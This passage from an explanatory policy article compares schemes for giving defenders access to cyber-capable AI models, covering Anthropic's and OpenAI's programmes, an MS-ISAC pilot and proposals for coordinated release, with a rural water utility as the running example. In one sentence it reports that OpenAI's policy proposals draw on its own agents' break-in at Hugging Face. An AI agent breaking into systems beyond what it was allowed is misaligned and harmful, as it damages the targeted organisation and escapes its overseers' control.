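Public bodies would know when they would get access and could prepare for it. CISA would have had a place in the schedule in April, even if Microsoft got access first. The utility could keep relying on MS-ISAC, which would have its own access date.

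The coordinator would have much less leverage than it has with software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw can publish it if the vendor ignores the deadline, which gives the vendor a reason to act. Here, only the developer can release the model. A developer that found a new danger might also have a good reason to miss the deadline. The process would therefore need to be backed by a contract or a law, and no legislature has passed such a law.

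### OpenAI's October blueprint

OpenAI wants governments to do more of this through legislation. On 21 October it published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, policy proposals that draw on its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI asks governments to require developers, the services that host models, and the organisations that use them to secure the systems they control. It also asks for investment in cybersecurity, stronger public institutions and advanced AI for defenders.

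Legal duties would apply to companies that ignore voluntary schemes, and with more money, public institutions could become better recipients of access and better judges of who else should get it. OpenAI would also gain, since it sells the kind of tools it wants defenders to have. The plan may take effect too late, because OpenAI describes defenders' present advantage as brief and legislatures rarely act quickly. A security duty could hurt the rural utility if it took effect before the investment arrived, because the same two employees would have to prove compliance as well as make the repairs.

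### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who decides | Main criterion | Who pays | Custody | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVP, lower two tiers | Anthropic | Identity, security and, for attack testing, skill | User | Retained data, login rules, a user limit for attack testing | Reapply after seven days |
| CVP, top tier | Anthropic with the US government | Authority to test critical systems | User | Stricter controls and fewer users | Reapply, and keep any lower tier |
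| TAC and Daybreak | OpenAI | Trust, need and defensive impact | User, or OpenAI through subsidies | Vetting, monitoring and quotas | OpenAI remains the judge |
| Credits | Developer | Public role and limited resources | Developer | Rules of the model in use | Pay the usual price |
| Suppliers | Developer approves the supplier, which picks customers | A contract | Usually the customer | Customer never controls the model | Find another supplier |
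| OSS Scanner | Anthropic | Importance of the project | Anthropic | Maintainer gets only reports | Ordinary disclosure reports |
| MS-ISAC pilot | OpenAI with MS-ISAC | Public-sector or water defence | OpenAI subsidises access | Guided use | Other MS-ISAC services |
| Independent body (proposal) | Its own board | Common rules | Its own funding | Binding commitments | Possible review |
| Coordinated process (proposal) | Neutral coordinator | Published order | Undecided | Developer's controls | A written reason |

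The rural utility is much more likely never to apply to these programmes than to be refused by one, because its two employees are busy and may not know which scheme covers them. A developer that reports only how many applicants it accepts would miss organisations like this one. MS-ISAC or a state security office could find them by taking a list of every water system in its area and calling those that had received no help.
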